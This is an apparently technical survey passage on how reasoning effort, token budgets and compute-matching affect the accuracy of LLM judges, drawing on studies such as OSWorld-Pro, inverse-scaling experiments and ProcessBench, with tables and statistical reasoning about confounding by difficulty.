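Luna and Gemini very probably ran at medium effort in the main runs, because medium reproduces their original token use and high clearly doesn't. DeepSeek's token use at its default setting falls between that of its medium and high runs. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the default was already close to high.

In the baseline run, which repeated the original request without an effort setting, Luna gave the same verdict as before in only 83.6% of cases. At high effort, it did so in 83.7%. Comparing verdicts alone would therefore have shown almost nothing about Luna's effort level, whereas the token counts differed clearly between levels.

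DeepSeek's service also seems to have changed during the eight days. The new requests were identical to the old ones, but the reported prompt length matched for only 5 of 103 pieces of writing. DeepSeek's new default run, which had no effort setting, agreed with the main run on 80.4% of verdicts. The medium and high runs, made the same day as the new default run, agreed with it on more than 86%, so waiting eight days changed more verdicts than changing the effort level did. It's probably best to run all the points of a curve on the same day, in mixed order.

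### High effort on rubric grading

Raising the effort to high on all 5,003 cases had almost no effect on accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the high-effort runs with the main runs for three judges on nine sets of cases. Accuracy rose in 12 of the 27 comparisons and fell in 15. The only difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons was a gain of 2.5 points for Gemini on essays by language learners, where its accuracy had been 29.8%.

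Across all nine sets combined, no judge's accuracy changed by more than 0.5 points, and the 95% intervals rule out a gain of more than 1.2 points. High effort cost 25% more than medium for Luna, 33% more for DeepSeek and 108% more for Gemini.

A possible reason is that many of the errors didn't come from too little thinking. The study also included Jev, which gives its verdict without writing reasoning. On Jev's 84 most confident errors on graded scales, the three judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts in the main runs and 97.2% at high effort. Independent errors would have produced about half as many matches. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions missing from the rubric. If so, a judge can't work them out by thinking longer about the same text.

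This is good evidence that accuracy is flat between medium and high effort for Luna and Gemini on these cases. The evidence is weaker for DeepSeek, whose starting effort level was probably already near high. None of the judges ran at low effort, without thinking, or above high, so accuracy could still rise with effort below medium or above high.

### Six effort levels on computer-use agents

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of settings. It is a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer, with 305 tasks and 2,814 subgoals that the agent must complete in order. The judge receives the whole record of an attempt, which can include hundreds of screenshots, in one request. For every step, it decides which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. Human annotators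 labelled the same steps.

All three judges belong to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Sol is the largest, Terra is in the middle and Luna is the smallest. The table shows output tokens per task and the percentage of subgoals whose final completion status the judge got right:

| Effort | Sol tokens | Sol correct | Terra tokens | Terra correct | Luna tokens | Luna correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,069 | 83.8 | 1,961 | 91.5 | 1,932 | 84.3 |
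| Low | 2,706 | 89.1 | 2,609 | 89.1 | 2,309 | 88.5 |
| Medium | 3,631 | 92.9 | 2,925 | 89.6 | 2,942 | 85.1 |
| High | 4,900 | 93.7 | 4,168 | 92.2 | 6,713 | 84.0 |
| Xhigh | 7,072 | 93.9 | 7,192 | 92.6 | 11,736 | 87.3 |
| Max | 12,004 | 94.1 | 18,266 | 93.9 | 18,111 | 91.2 |

With effort set to none, each judge writes about 2,000 tokens per task, presumably for the verdict. Subtracting these from the totals at other settings gives a rough estimate of thinking tokens. At high effort, the estimate is about 4,800 for Luna, 2,800 for Sol and 2,200 for Terra. At max, Sol uses about 9,900 and the two smaller models each use more than 16,000.

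The same label also means different things on different tasks. Going from medium to high multiplied Luna's thinking by almost five here, but by only 1.8 on the rubrics of Rao and Callison-Burch. Effort labels rank the levels for one model, but the difference in thinking between two levels depends on the model and the cases. The horizontal axis of a scaling curve should therefore show the tokens the judge used, with the labels beside the points.

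Most scores rose with effort. Each of the four step-level decisions has a macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" labels so that the rarer label counts equally. Sol's mean score across the four decisions rose from 74.8 without thinking to 82.0 at xhigh, and was the same at max. Humans scored 95.4.

The judges got worse at assessing feasibility with more thinking, which that mean does not show. Sol's feasibility score fell from 67.5 without thinking to 61.9 at max, and Terra's fell from 65.2 to 62.0, though not steadily. Humans called 15.3% of subgoals infeasible, while Sol called 9.7% infeasible without thinking and only 5.1% at max. Wang and colleagues conclude that more reasoning makes the judges overestimate what is feasible. A feasibility verdict counts only if the judge has identified the right subgoals, so each effort level is scored on a somewhat different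 set of steps, which slightly complicates the comparison. But Sol identified the subgoals well at every level, and its drop in "infeasible" verdicts is also consistent with overestimating feasibility.

Models sometimes scored higher with no thinking than with a low setting. Terra's mean step score was 77.2 with none, 75.6 with low and 76.2 with medium, and it exceeded the no-thinking score only at xhigh. Going from none to low barely changed Luna's score but raised Sol's by 3.6 points. Wang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a low setting may cut explicit reasoning short, while a model with thinking off relies on computation inside its layers. Someone who compared only none and low would have concluded that thinking helps Sol and hurts Terra.

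Raising the effort setting on a smaller model was sometimes more cost-effective than using a larger model. Terra at max scored 80.9 for $155.04, slightly above Sol at medium, which scored 80.1 for $198.52. Luna at max matched Terra at low for about a sixth of the cost. These costs depend heavily on the task. Each request contained about 145,000 input tokens, so even a nearly sixfold increase in Sol's output raised its total cost by only 32%. With short inputs, extra thinking accounts for a much larger share of the cost.

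### Why three labels can't show the shape of a curve

Many papers test only low, medium and high, often to check a judge they have already chosen. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to assess answers to questions that require combining several facts. Sol made five pass/fail decisions about each answer, such as whether the evidence supported every reasoning step and whether the final answer was correct. They compared its decisions with human ones on 2,598 answers:

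| Effort | Mean agreement | Mean F1 for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.88% | 0.897 |
| Medium | 97.96% | 0.902 |
| High | 99.07% | 0.962 |

The gain from low to high effort is 1.19 points, with a 95% interval from 0.90 to 1.50. It looks small because most answers pass, so a judge that passed everything would already average 87.4%. High effort removed more than half of the remaining disagreements.

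Chu and colleagues also used the judge to estimate the share of answers with fully reliable reasoning, and higher effort did not improve this estimate. It was 1.54 points below the human figure at low effort and 1.85 points below at high effort. The difference between those gaps is well within the uncertainty, so low effort would have worked about as well for this purpose.

The agreement figures seem to show a curve that is flat from low to medium and then rises sharply. Whether the real curve has that shape depends on the number of tokens at each level, and the comparison lists only the labels. Let a be agreement and t the average number of thinking tokens. Returns diminish if the first step gains more per token than the second:

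(a_medium − a_low) / (t_medium − t_low) > (a_high − a_medium) / (t_high − t_medium).

The gain was 0.08 points from low to medium effort and 1.11 points from medium to high, so returns diminished only if the second step added at least 14 times as many tokens as the first. In OSWorld-Pro, the second step added 1.4 times as many tokens as the first for Sol, 3.9 times for Terra and 6 times for Luna. If the ratio was similar here, returns were increasing.

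But the gain of 0.08 points is very uncertain. If its margin of error is about 0.3 points, as it is for the whole gain from low to high, the true first gain could be 0.35 points, leaving 0.84 for the second. The required ratio would then fall from 14 to 2.4, which is below the ratios for Terra and Luna. Sol's own ratio of 1.4 would still imply increasing returns, but it comes from a different task, and Luna's figures show how much such ratios can vary. So the three results are compatible with increasing returns, diminishing returns or a straight line.

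Testing only three neighbouring levels can also miss a change of direction. In OSWorld-Pro, Luna's subgoal accuracy was 88.5% at low, 85.1% at medium and 84.0% at high, then 87.3% at xhigh and 91.2% at max. Errors within a task are probably related, so the dip is less certain than it would be with 2,814 independent subgoals. Still, an experimenter who stopped at high would have concluded that more thinking made Luna less accurate, whereas comparing only low with max would have led to the opposite conclusion.

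## Does a longer trace cause a better verdict?

Raising a cap or an effort setting shows what happens when an experimenter makes a judge think more. Many papers instead look at the lengths a model chose by itself, and describe the result in nearly the same words. A statement such as "longer reasoning is less accurate" can refer to any of these measurements:

- The correlation across cases. The judge assesses each case once, and the analyst compares the accuracy of long and short traces.
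- The correlation across repeated samples. The judge assesses the same case many times, and the analyst checks whether its longer attempts are right more or less often.
- The effect of the budget. The experimenter changes the limit or the effort setting, reruns the same cases and compares accuracy.

Only the budget experiment controls the length of the trace. The correlations use the lengths the judge produced on its own, and they can be negative even when a larger budget improves the verdicts.

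### An example with easy and hard cases

Take an invented judge with 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones. Every trace would naturally run past 1,000 tokens, and none reaches 8,000.

| | Tokens used, 1,000 cap | Correct | Tokens used, 8,000 cap | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 1,000 | 85% | 1,500 | 95% |
| Hard cases | 1,000 | 55% | 4,000 | 65% |
| All cases | 1,000 | 70% | 2,750 | 80% |

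Raising the cap from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens adds 10 points of accuracy on both easy and hard cases. But an analyst who had only the 8,000-token run would see accuracy fall from 95% to 65% as traces grew from 1,500 to 4,000 tokens, a loss of 12 points per 1,000 tokens. If the analyst then capped the judge at 1,000 tokens, accuracy would fall by 10 points. Difficulty is a confounder because harder cases lead to both longer traces and more wrong verdicts, so length and error are correlated even though neither causes the other.

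Now suppose the judge assesses each hard case many times. On each case, half its traces stop at 3,000 tokens and are right 75% of the time, and half stop at 5,000 tokens and are right 55% of the time. Difficulty can't explain this gap, because both groups cover the same cases. The extra 2,000 tokens may still have done no harm. If the software had forced a verdict at 1,000 tokens, the shorter traces might have been right 65% of the time and the longer ones 45%. Finishing would then have added 10 points to both groups, and the longer traces would already have been less accurate at 1,000 tokens, perhaps because the judge had misread a response early on.

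A standard identity separates the two correlations. For each sample of case i, let t be the thinking tokens in thousands, and let c be 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Then

Cov(t, c) = Cov(t̄ᵢ, c̄ᵢ) + E[Covᵢ(t, c)],

where the bars are averages for each case and the last term is the average covariance within a case. In the example the terms are −0.1875 and −0.05, so differences between cases produce about four fifths of the association. A single run over the benchmark gives only the total. Neither term contains the effect of the cap.

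Human data show that time spent and success can be related in opposite ways within and across puzzles. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed 4,091 human attempts at 400 visual puzzles. On the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted roughly a quarter longer than failed ones, but puzzles that more people solved took less time. These two relations nearly cancelled, so successful and failed attempts took about the same time overall.

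### Controlling for difficulty in the o3-mini study

In *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini 4,428 Olympiad-level maths problems. They used a logistic regression to relate reasoning tokens to correctness, controlling for four levels of difficulty and six areas of mathematics. Each additional 1,000 tokens was associated with a drop in accuracy of 3.16 points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 for o3-mini at high effort.

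The same study also found that raising o3-mini's effort from medium to high made it about 4 points more accurate and more than doubled the tokens it used. Within each effort setting, though, accuracy was lower for longer traces.

Longer traces can explain most of the drop in slope from 1.96 to 0.81 at high effort, so the drop doesn't show that tokens do less damage there. If every trace doubles in length and the gap between easy and hard problems stays the same, the slope per token halves, from 1.96 to 0.98. Ballon and colleagues also attribute the drop mainly to the longer traces.

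The paper offers two explanations for the negative slopes. Models may reason longer on problems they can't solve, or longer reasoning may itself be more likely to go wrong. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The four difficulty levels are coarse, and two problems that humans place at the same level may differ a lot in difficulty for o3-mini, so some confounding probably remains.

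The relationship between trace length and accuracy also depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports accuracy on MATH500 for answers sorted by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from a peak of 93.3% to 44.4% in the longest tenth, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking still scored 84.4% in its longest tenth, only a few points below its peak.

### Repeated samples of the same question

Comparing many answers to the same question removes the effect of its difficulty. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had ten reasoning models answer each of 498 maths and science questions 16 times. They subtracted the question's average trace length from the length of each trace, did the same with correctness, and correlated the differences. Questions that a model always got right or always got wrong dropped out, since they can't show which traces do better.

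For most models, the shorter traces were more often right. *ShorterBetter* (2025) found the same with two small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, whose wrong answers were about 5,500 and 5,900 tokens longer than their right answers to the same problem. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found a relation between length and accuracy mainly on questions the model could sometimes solve. On those questions, accuracy peaked near or just below the average length of a correct answer and was lower for both shorter and longer answers.

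Feng and colleagues slightly weaken their design by spreading the 16 samples for most models over four sampling temperatures, since temperature could affect both trace length and accuracy. Repeated samples should use identical settings.

They also ran two experiments to look for causes. Choosing the shortest of 64 answers improved accuracy for most models, which they count as causal evidence. This result shows that length is useful for choosing between answers, but it can't show that shortening a trace would improve it, because no trace was changed.

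The other experiment did change the traces. The researchers took wrong attempts by DeepSeek-R1, deleted the last abandoned line of reasoning, and let the model continue eight times from what remained. It reached the right answer in 23.8% of continuations, compared with 9.7% when the abandoned reasoning stayed in and 22.6% when a short summary replaced it. This suggests that wrong turns are a common cause of longer traces and wrong answers, because they add tokens and mislead the reasoning that follows. If so, the content of the extra tokens does more damage than their number.

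### Both designs in "Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute"

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, used requested budgets and repeated samples on the same tasks.

In the controlled overthinking design, the prompt combines a phrase such as "think harder" with a token limit, for example 1,024 or 4,096. OpenAI's models are run at low, medium or high effort instead. Models follow such requests only loosely, so each point on the curve shows the average accuracy at one requested budget, plotted at the average number of tokens the model used. A weakness of this design is that the prompt's wording changes along with the trace length. If a curve starts at zero tokens, that point comes from switching thinking off, so it may differ from the others in more than length.

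In natural overthinking, the prompt doesn't mention a budget. The model answers each question five times, and the analyst ranks the five traces by length. The curve shows the average accuracy across questions at each rank, from shortest to longest. Each question contributes one trace to every point, so the mix of easy and hard questions stays the same along the curve. But the experiment doesn't control trace length, so an early mistake can still produce both a long trace and a wrong answer.

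The designs' results differed most on 200 logic-grid puzzles. Larger requested budgets made Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini more accurate overall, though Opus 4's accuracy dipped at intermediate budgets. But among repeated samples ranked by length, both models' longer traces were less accurate. Someone who saw only the ranked samples might have given the models smaller budgets, and the models would have solved fewer puzzles.

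Gema and colleagues suggest that models overthink more when they choose how long to reason. When they read the traces, they found that the longest ones often contained repeated guesses and second-guessing. This fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that the attempt had already gone wrong for some other reason and the trace grew longer as a result.

On another task, the models counted two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant mathematics. The answer was always 2. Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both designs, which is good evidence that asking it to think more made it worse. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% on its shortest traces to 30% on its longest. It showed no such drop when the requested budget changed, so the evidence that longer thinking harmed it is much weaker. The researchers built these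 tasks to provoke failures, and accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high with longer reasoning.

The choice of analysis can also reverse the result of a single experiment. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) randomly assigned prompts that asked for no reasoning, about 3, 7 or 15 steps, or any number of steps. On questions chosen for their deep uncertainty, asking for reasoning lowered the score by 17.3 points, but an analysis by the number of steps the models wrote gave the opposite result. Bogdan had chosen assigned length as the main measure in advance, because models partly determine how many steps they write. What counts as a correct answer is less clear for some of these questions, which include ethical dilemmas and forecasts for the 2030s.

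*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how models interpret words such as "some" and "or", has a cleaner design. It varies the cap on thinking from 64 to 2,048 tokens while keeping the weights and prompt template fixed, and it bases its claims about the amount of thinking on comparisons between these caps. In a separate analysis, it sorts eight uncapped samples per item by length. It also treats changing the effort level and turning thinking on or off as separate comparisons, because they change the prompt too.

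### Letting long traces finish

*Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) shows how a larger budget can help a model whose longer traces are less accurate. Every 2,048 thinking tokens in a trace by Qwen3.5-9B, the software copied the text so far, closed the thinking and prompted the model for an answer, leaving the full trace unchanged. Every budget is tested on the same traces, so differences in accuracy between budgets can't come from sampling different ones.

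On 1,276 hard problems, accuracy rose up to the limit of about 32,000 tokens. At that point 213 traces were unfinished, and continuing them to 80,000 tokens produced 32 more correct answers. But the traces that reached the limit were the least accurate, and on most benchmarks longer traces were less accurate than shorter ones.

Difficulty accounts for part of that. To control for it, Lorup compared pairs of traces on the same problem, one right and one wrong. The shorter trace was right in 60% of 387 pairs, with a 95% interval from 54% to 65%. On a different set of problems, the shorter trace was right in 54% of pairs and the interval included 50%, so the effect is modest. Lorup concludes that a larger budget helps by letting long traces finish, and that length itself doesn't help.

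The second half of that conclusion is a little too strong, because some of the late thinking was clearly useful. On the hard problems, 54% of the thinking tokens came after the model's answer had stopped changing, but one can only tell afterwards when that happened. Stopping as soon as three successive answers agreed lowered the score by 9.2 points, because the model would have gone on to correct many of those answers.

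Lorup also trained the model mainly on its own shortest correct solutions. The resulting model, Concise-9B, wrote about a third fewer tokens and scored 82.0% on 8,983 problems, compared with 82.2% for the original. When both models could write up to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of the hard problems, so some of the hardest problems did need the longer traces, though most problems didn't.

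### What is known about judges?

All of these studies measured models that solve problems or answer questions. Very little comparable work exists on judges, and there seems to be no published analysis of whether a judge's longer verdicts on the same case are more or less accurate than its shorter ones.

Difficulty seems to affect judges too. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), two reasoning models that checked whether solutions were correct got better at both accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones as the problems got easier. Li and Wagle's curve for Thinking Jev, which covers some grading questions, shows the same pattern as Lorup's. Accuracy rose with the budget, but almost all the remaining errors came from traces that hit the limit.

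Most studies of judges change a setting, and the results vary. When Grayzel raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 2,400 to 10,400 reasoning tokens per proof, ten of its 200 pass/fail decisions changed, and the changes cancelled out. On a different sample of proofs, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with humans rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at xhigh. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports 96.4% accuracy at low effort and 96.5% at the default.

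A small average effect can also hide large effects on individual tasks. In the experiment by Laddha and colleagues, Qwen3-4B gained only 0.25 points overall from the larger budget and the different prompt used with it, but 23 points when judging answers to WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning about pronouns. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges were more accurate with thinking on than off, but that comparison doesn't show how accuracy varies with trace length.

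The missing analysis would require no new data from anyone who already samples several verdicts per case for a majority vote and stores the token count with each one. They would need to compare verdicts on the same case, with the same responses in the same order. Holding only the question fixed isn't enough, because a long, muddled answer takes more tokens to check and is also easier to misjudge.

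### Which design answers which question?

| Question | Design |
|---|---|
| Would a higher limit make this judge more accurate? | Change only the limit, rerun the same cases, and plot accuracy against the tokens used |
| When two verdicts on a case disagree, is the shorter one more likely to be right? | Sample each case repeatedly at fixed settings and compare lengths within the case |
| Does a wrong turn in the trace mislead the judge? | Remove it from the trace and let the judge continue |
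| Which verdicts should a person check? | Run the judge once on every case and relate length to errors |

Using trace length to flag doubtful verdicts depends on long traces marking hard cases, so difficulty is no longer a nuisance here. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested output length as a sign of confidence in eight models. It measured AUROC, the probability that the signal ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Length scored between 0.84 and 0.93 on MATH500 and between 0.08 and 0.22 lower on problems outside that domain, so anyone using length to flag doubtful verdicts should set the threshold on their own cases.

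## How should compute be counted when one judge thinks longer and another votes?

Plotting accuracy against thinking tokens works well when every point on the curve comes from a single trace by the same judge. It works less well for comparing one 8,000-token trace with eight 1,000-token traces, because the two methods use the same number of thinking tokens but differ in how much text the judge reads, what the provider charges and how long the user waits. A matched-compute comparison gives both methods the same amount of one stated resource, and the choice of resource can determine which method scores higher.

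### Six units

- Calls are the number of times the experimenter runs the judge. They are easy to count, but one call may produce ten tokens and another 30,000.
- Output tokens are everything the judge writes. For a reasoning judge, most of them are thinking tokens.
- All tokens also include the input, which contains the instructions, the question and the responses.
- Floating-point operations (FLOPs) are the additions and multiplications that the hardware performs. They allow comparisons between models of different sizes.
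- Money is the provider's charge, or the cost of the hardware.
- Waiting time runs from the first request to the final verdict.

For a model with P parameters that processes n tokens in one call, a common approximation is

FLOPs ≈ 2Pn + 2ℓdn²,

where ℓ is the number of layers and d is their width. The first term counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter for every token. The second term is for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to all the earlier ones. It grows with the square of the length, so long traces cost slightly more per token than short ones. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and P then counts only that part. For a closed model, P is usually secret, so experimenters have to use tokens or money.

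### One comparison in all six units

The table compares how much of each resource two methods use with a hypothetical judge that has 32 billion parameters, 64 layers and a width of 5,120. The input is 2,000 tokens long. One method makes a single call with 8,000 thinking tokens, and the other makes eight calls with 1,000 thinking tokens each and takes the majority verdict. In this example, input tokens cost $1 per million, output tokens cost $5 per million, and the judge writes 50 tokens per second. The table leaves out the few tokens in the verdict and the time needed to read the input. The last column shows how long the single trace could be if it used as much of each resource as the eight calls do.

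| Unit | One long call | Eight short calls | Thinking tokens for one call at matched compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1 | 8 | – |
| Output tokens | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| All tokens | 10,000 | 24,000 | 22,000 |
| FLOPs | 7.1 × 10¹⁴ | 15.8 × 10¹⁴ | about 18,500 |
| Money | 4.2 cents | 5.6 cents | 10,800 |
| Waiting time | 160 seconds | 20 seconds | 1,000 |

An experimenter could truthfully describe any trace length from 1,000 to 22,000 tokens as matched to the eight votes. If the judge's accuracy depends on its thinking budget, the definition of matched compute could determine whether the long trace beats the votes.

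The table assumes that the judge processes the input again for every call. With prefix caching, software can store the result of reading the input and reuse it. Both methods then process 10,000 tokens, and the eight calls need slightly fewer FLOPs than the long one (6.7 × 10¹⁴), because their short traces need less attention computation. How much money this saves depends on the provider's prices. If cached input cost a tenth of the normal price, the eight calls would cost 4.3 cents, almost the same as the long call.

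Voting saves waiting time only if the eight calls run simultaneously, which takes more hardware or memory at that moment. If they run one after another, they also take 160 seconds. Real traces differ in length, so a vote that needs all eight verdicts has to wait for the slowest.

Measured token counts and running times can diverge in the same way. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compares a vote over five readings of the evidence with a "Tribunal", in which the same model plays several roles. Per claim, the Tribunal used 3.7 calls, 17,244 tokens and 111 seconds, while the vote used 5.5 calls, 18,678 tokens and 192 seconds. The vote used about 8% more tokens but took 73% longer, which the paper attributes to the Tribunal's shorter calls. Since the Tribunal processed more tokens per call than the vote, its calls were probably shorter only in the text the model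 generated, and generating a token takes longer than reading one. The Tribunal's accuracy was 10.7 percentage points lower than the vote's.

### Costs that are easy to miss

Showing a judge each pair of responses in both orders doubles the number of calls. Finding the best of n responses takes n − 1 comparisons in a knockout tournament and n(n − 1)/2 in a round robin, which compares every pair. For eight responses, a knockout takes 7 comparisons and a round robin takes 28. Using both orders and three votes per order raises these to 42 and 168 calls, though a paper might describe either design as "three votes".

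Grouping several questions into one call is a common way to save compute. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* discusses judges that check several rubric criteria at once. Checking ten criteria against a 20,000-token record takes 200,000 input tokens in separate calls but little more than 20,000 in one call. The judge may also use fewer reasoning tokens on each criterion, so the two designs can differ in accuracy as well as compute.

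Counting only output tokens can exaggerate the difference between two compute budgets. Laddha and colleagues capped their judges at 10 or 8,192 output tokens, a ratio of about 819 to 1. The judges also read the question, the reference and the response. If that input were 1,000 tokens long, a judge would process at most 1,010 tokens under the small cap and 9,192 under the large one, a ratio of about 9 to 1.

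If a judge writes very little, counting only output tokens misses nearly all the compute it uses. *BOSS* (2026), a method for generating and selecting answers under a token cap, uses a judge that writes at most four tokens to choose between two answers. The cap covers every token the models read or write, so the full prompt counts again each time a comparison is repeated. For a 200-token problem with two 1,000-token answers, three comparisons would use up to 6,612 tokens, of which the judge writes at most 12.

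*BOSS* also distinguishes the budget from the amount used. The software starts a call only if the remaining budget covers the whole prompt and the longest output allowed, so methods can leave different amounts unused. The paper therefore reports the average tokens used and adds a comparison at approximately equal cost.

Hariri and colleagues propose a general rule for such totals:

C_total = C_generation + C_evaluation,

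where evaluation covers any scoring of the outputs, any checks on when to stop and the final decision. Discarded outputs count too. For a judge that votes, tallying eight labels costs practically nothing, but having another model read eight traces and write a final verdict adds a call with a long input. Dropping unreliable votes after they are complete saves no compute. To save any, the procedure has to stop before it generates them.

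They recommend reporting waiting time, throughput and peak memory separately because, unlike tokens, these can't simply be added up across calls. Their own results show that the number of samples can be a poor measure of compute. They drew 80 answers per problem from gpt-oss-20b at each effort level. At high effort, 16% of the answers reached the cap of 81,920 tokens, and at low effort none did. The horizontal axis of the plot comparing these runs is the number of answers, which leaves out the compute used by the model that scored them.

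### Eight votes or one call per step?

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, by Kim, Wu and colleagues, is one of the most direct comparisons of ways to use compute for judging. One experiment uses the ProcessBench benchmark, where the task is to find the first faulty step in a maths solution. Solutions have 7.56 steps on average, so judging each step once takes about as many calls as taking eight votes on the whole solution. Another method takes eight votes on every step.

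The table shows F1 scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on the four sources of problems, from school maths (GSM8K) to olympiad level:

| Method | Calls per solution | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1 | 83.9 | 78.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 | 75.5 |
| Eight votes | 8 | 82.2 | 80.4 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| One call per step | 7.56 | 80.3 | 82.2 | 77.0 | 75.0 | 78.6 |
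| Eight votes per step | about 60 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 78.9 | 80.3 | 82.8 |

Judging by steps beat voting by only 0.8 points for this judge, but by 2.5 to 3.9 points for the three other reasoning models tested. Judging by steps therefore seems better when both methods use the same number of calls.

Two judges can make the same number of calls but read different numbers of tokens. Suppose a question is 100 tokens long and its solution has eight steps of 50 tokens each. Leaving aside the instructions, a judge that votes eight times on the whole solution reads 500 tokens per vote, or 4,000 in total. A judge that checks each step in a separate call reads only the question and the solution up to that step, so it reads 2,600 tokens over eight calls.

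The difference in thinking could be much larger, but the paper doesn't report the output token counts that would show its size. If the judge needs 500 thinking tokens to check one step, a pass over the whole solution takes 4,000 tokens and eight votes take 32,000, while the eight step calls together take only 4,000. Judging by steps would then have won with an eighth of the thinking tokens. If the judge instead thinks for about the same time however much text it has to check, the two methods use similar amounts. The actual ratio is probably somewhere in between, so matching by calls probably understates the advantage of judging by steps.

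The two methods' call counts also match only on average. Voting always uses eight calls, while step judging uses one per step, so it makes three calls for a three-step solution and 15 for a 15-step one. School maths solutions probably have fewer steps than olympiad ones, so voting may have had more calls than step judging on GSM8K and fewer on the hardest problems.

Some of the step calls were also unnecessary. The final verdict is the earliest step that the judge marks as wrong, so a judge that checked the steps in order could stop at the first such mark and reach the same verdict. The user would wait longer, though, because the step calls could no longer all run at the same time.

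### Did longer thinking improve the judge?

Kim and colleagues state in the abstract of their paper (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026) that performance "improves monotonically with the number of reasoning tokens generated", meaning that it never falls as tokens increase.

The ProcessBench experiment adds compute by sampling more traces for a vote or by judging each step separately, but it never makes the judge write a longer trace for the same prompt. Judging steps separately also changes the prompt, the text being judged and the verdict, since the judge labels one step instead of naming the first faulty one. Dividing up the task probably helps by itself, as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has no training in long reasoning, improved from 45.0 to 60.0 when it judged steps separately. The experiment is good evidence for using more calls, but it doesn't show whether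 one longer trace would have done as well. Testing that would require another condition, such as a single trace extended by budget forcing until it used as many tokens as the eight votes.

The claim that performance never falls holds for the average scores of all four reasoning models as calls increase from one to about eight and then to about 60. It also holds in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and problem source. Both exceptions are on GSM8K. The score of the judge in the table fell from 83.9 to 82.2 with votes and to 80.3 with steps, but rose to 86.6 with both. Another judge, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 88.0 with eight votes but 86.8 with about 60 calls.

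With a single pass, all four judges scored highest on GSM8K, so they had less room to improve there. Judging each step also gives the judge more chances to reject a correct solution. If it wrongly rejected 2% of correct steps, it would reject about 14% of correct solutions averaging 7.56 steps. Voting on each step would remove many of these errors, which fits the recovery to 86.6. The drops could also be noise, since the paper gives no uncertainty intervals for these scores.

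### Eight candidates against 64

In their best-of-N experiment, Kim and colleagues had three generators answer problems from seven benchmarks of maths, code and science. They kept the total compute comparable by having reasoning judges choose among eight answers, while direct evaluators, which give a score without writing any reasoning, chose among 64.

The best reasoning method, which averaged a 32-billion-parameter judge's score for the whole answer with its scores for the steps, reached 52.0% when choosing among eight answers. The strongest direct evaluator, with 72 billion parameters, reached 50.6% when choosing among 64. This 1.4-point lead is much smaller than the lead of 4.30 to 6.63 points reported in the paper's introduction, apparently because that range comes from comparisons with weaker direct evaluators. One with 27 billion parameters scored 45.4%, 6.6 points behind the reasoning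 method. Kim and colleagues repeated the best-of-8 selection with the 32-billion-parameter judge and calculated a 96% interval from 47.6% to 55.6%. That interval includes the 72-billion-parameter evaluator's score, so the evidence that reasoning beats the best direct evaluator is weak.

They estimate compute by multiplying a model's parameters by the tokens it generates. In their example, a 70-billion-parameter generator writes 1,000 tokens per answer and a 7-billion-parameter judge writes 3,000 tokens about each:

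8 × (70 × 10⁹ × 1,000 + 7 × 10⁹ × 3,000) = 7.28 × 10¹⁴.

Doubling this number gives the FLOPs excluding attention, and the factor of two cancels when judges are compared. The bigger omission is the text that the judges read. A direct evaluator writes no reasoning, so nearly all of its compute goes to reading, and this method counts almost none of that compute.

The next table applies both ways of counting to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge and the 72-billion-parameter direct evaluator. It keeps the token counts from the example, assumes one judge call per answer, and leaves out the question and instructions. The values are parameters times tokens, in units of 10¹²:

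| Generator | Tokens counted | Best of 8, reasoning judge | Best of 64, direct evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Written only | 824 | 448 |
| 7 billion parameters | Written and read | 1,080 | 5,056 |
| 70 billion parameters | Written only | 1,328 | 4,480 |
| 70 billion parameters | Written and read | 1,584 | 9,088 |

With the small generator, the reasoning judge uses almost twice as much compute as the direct evaluator if only output tokens are counted, but about a fifth as much if input tokens are counted too. With the large generator, it uses less either way. The compute comparison therefore depends on the generator even when the judges stay the same, and an average over three generators of different sizes may not show this.

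Judging by steps uses additional compute. A separate 72-billion-parameter model first inserts markers to split each answer into about ten steps, and the judge then rereads the earlier steps in every call. If the splitting model rewrites a 1,000-token answer, it uses three quarters as much compute as the 32-billion-parameter judge does to write a 3,000-token trace. The formula includes the generator and the judge but not the splitting model.

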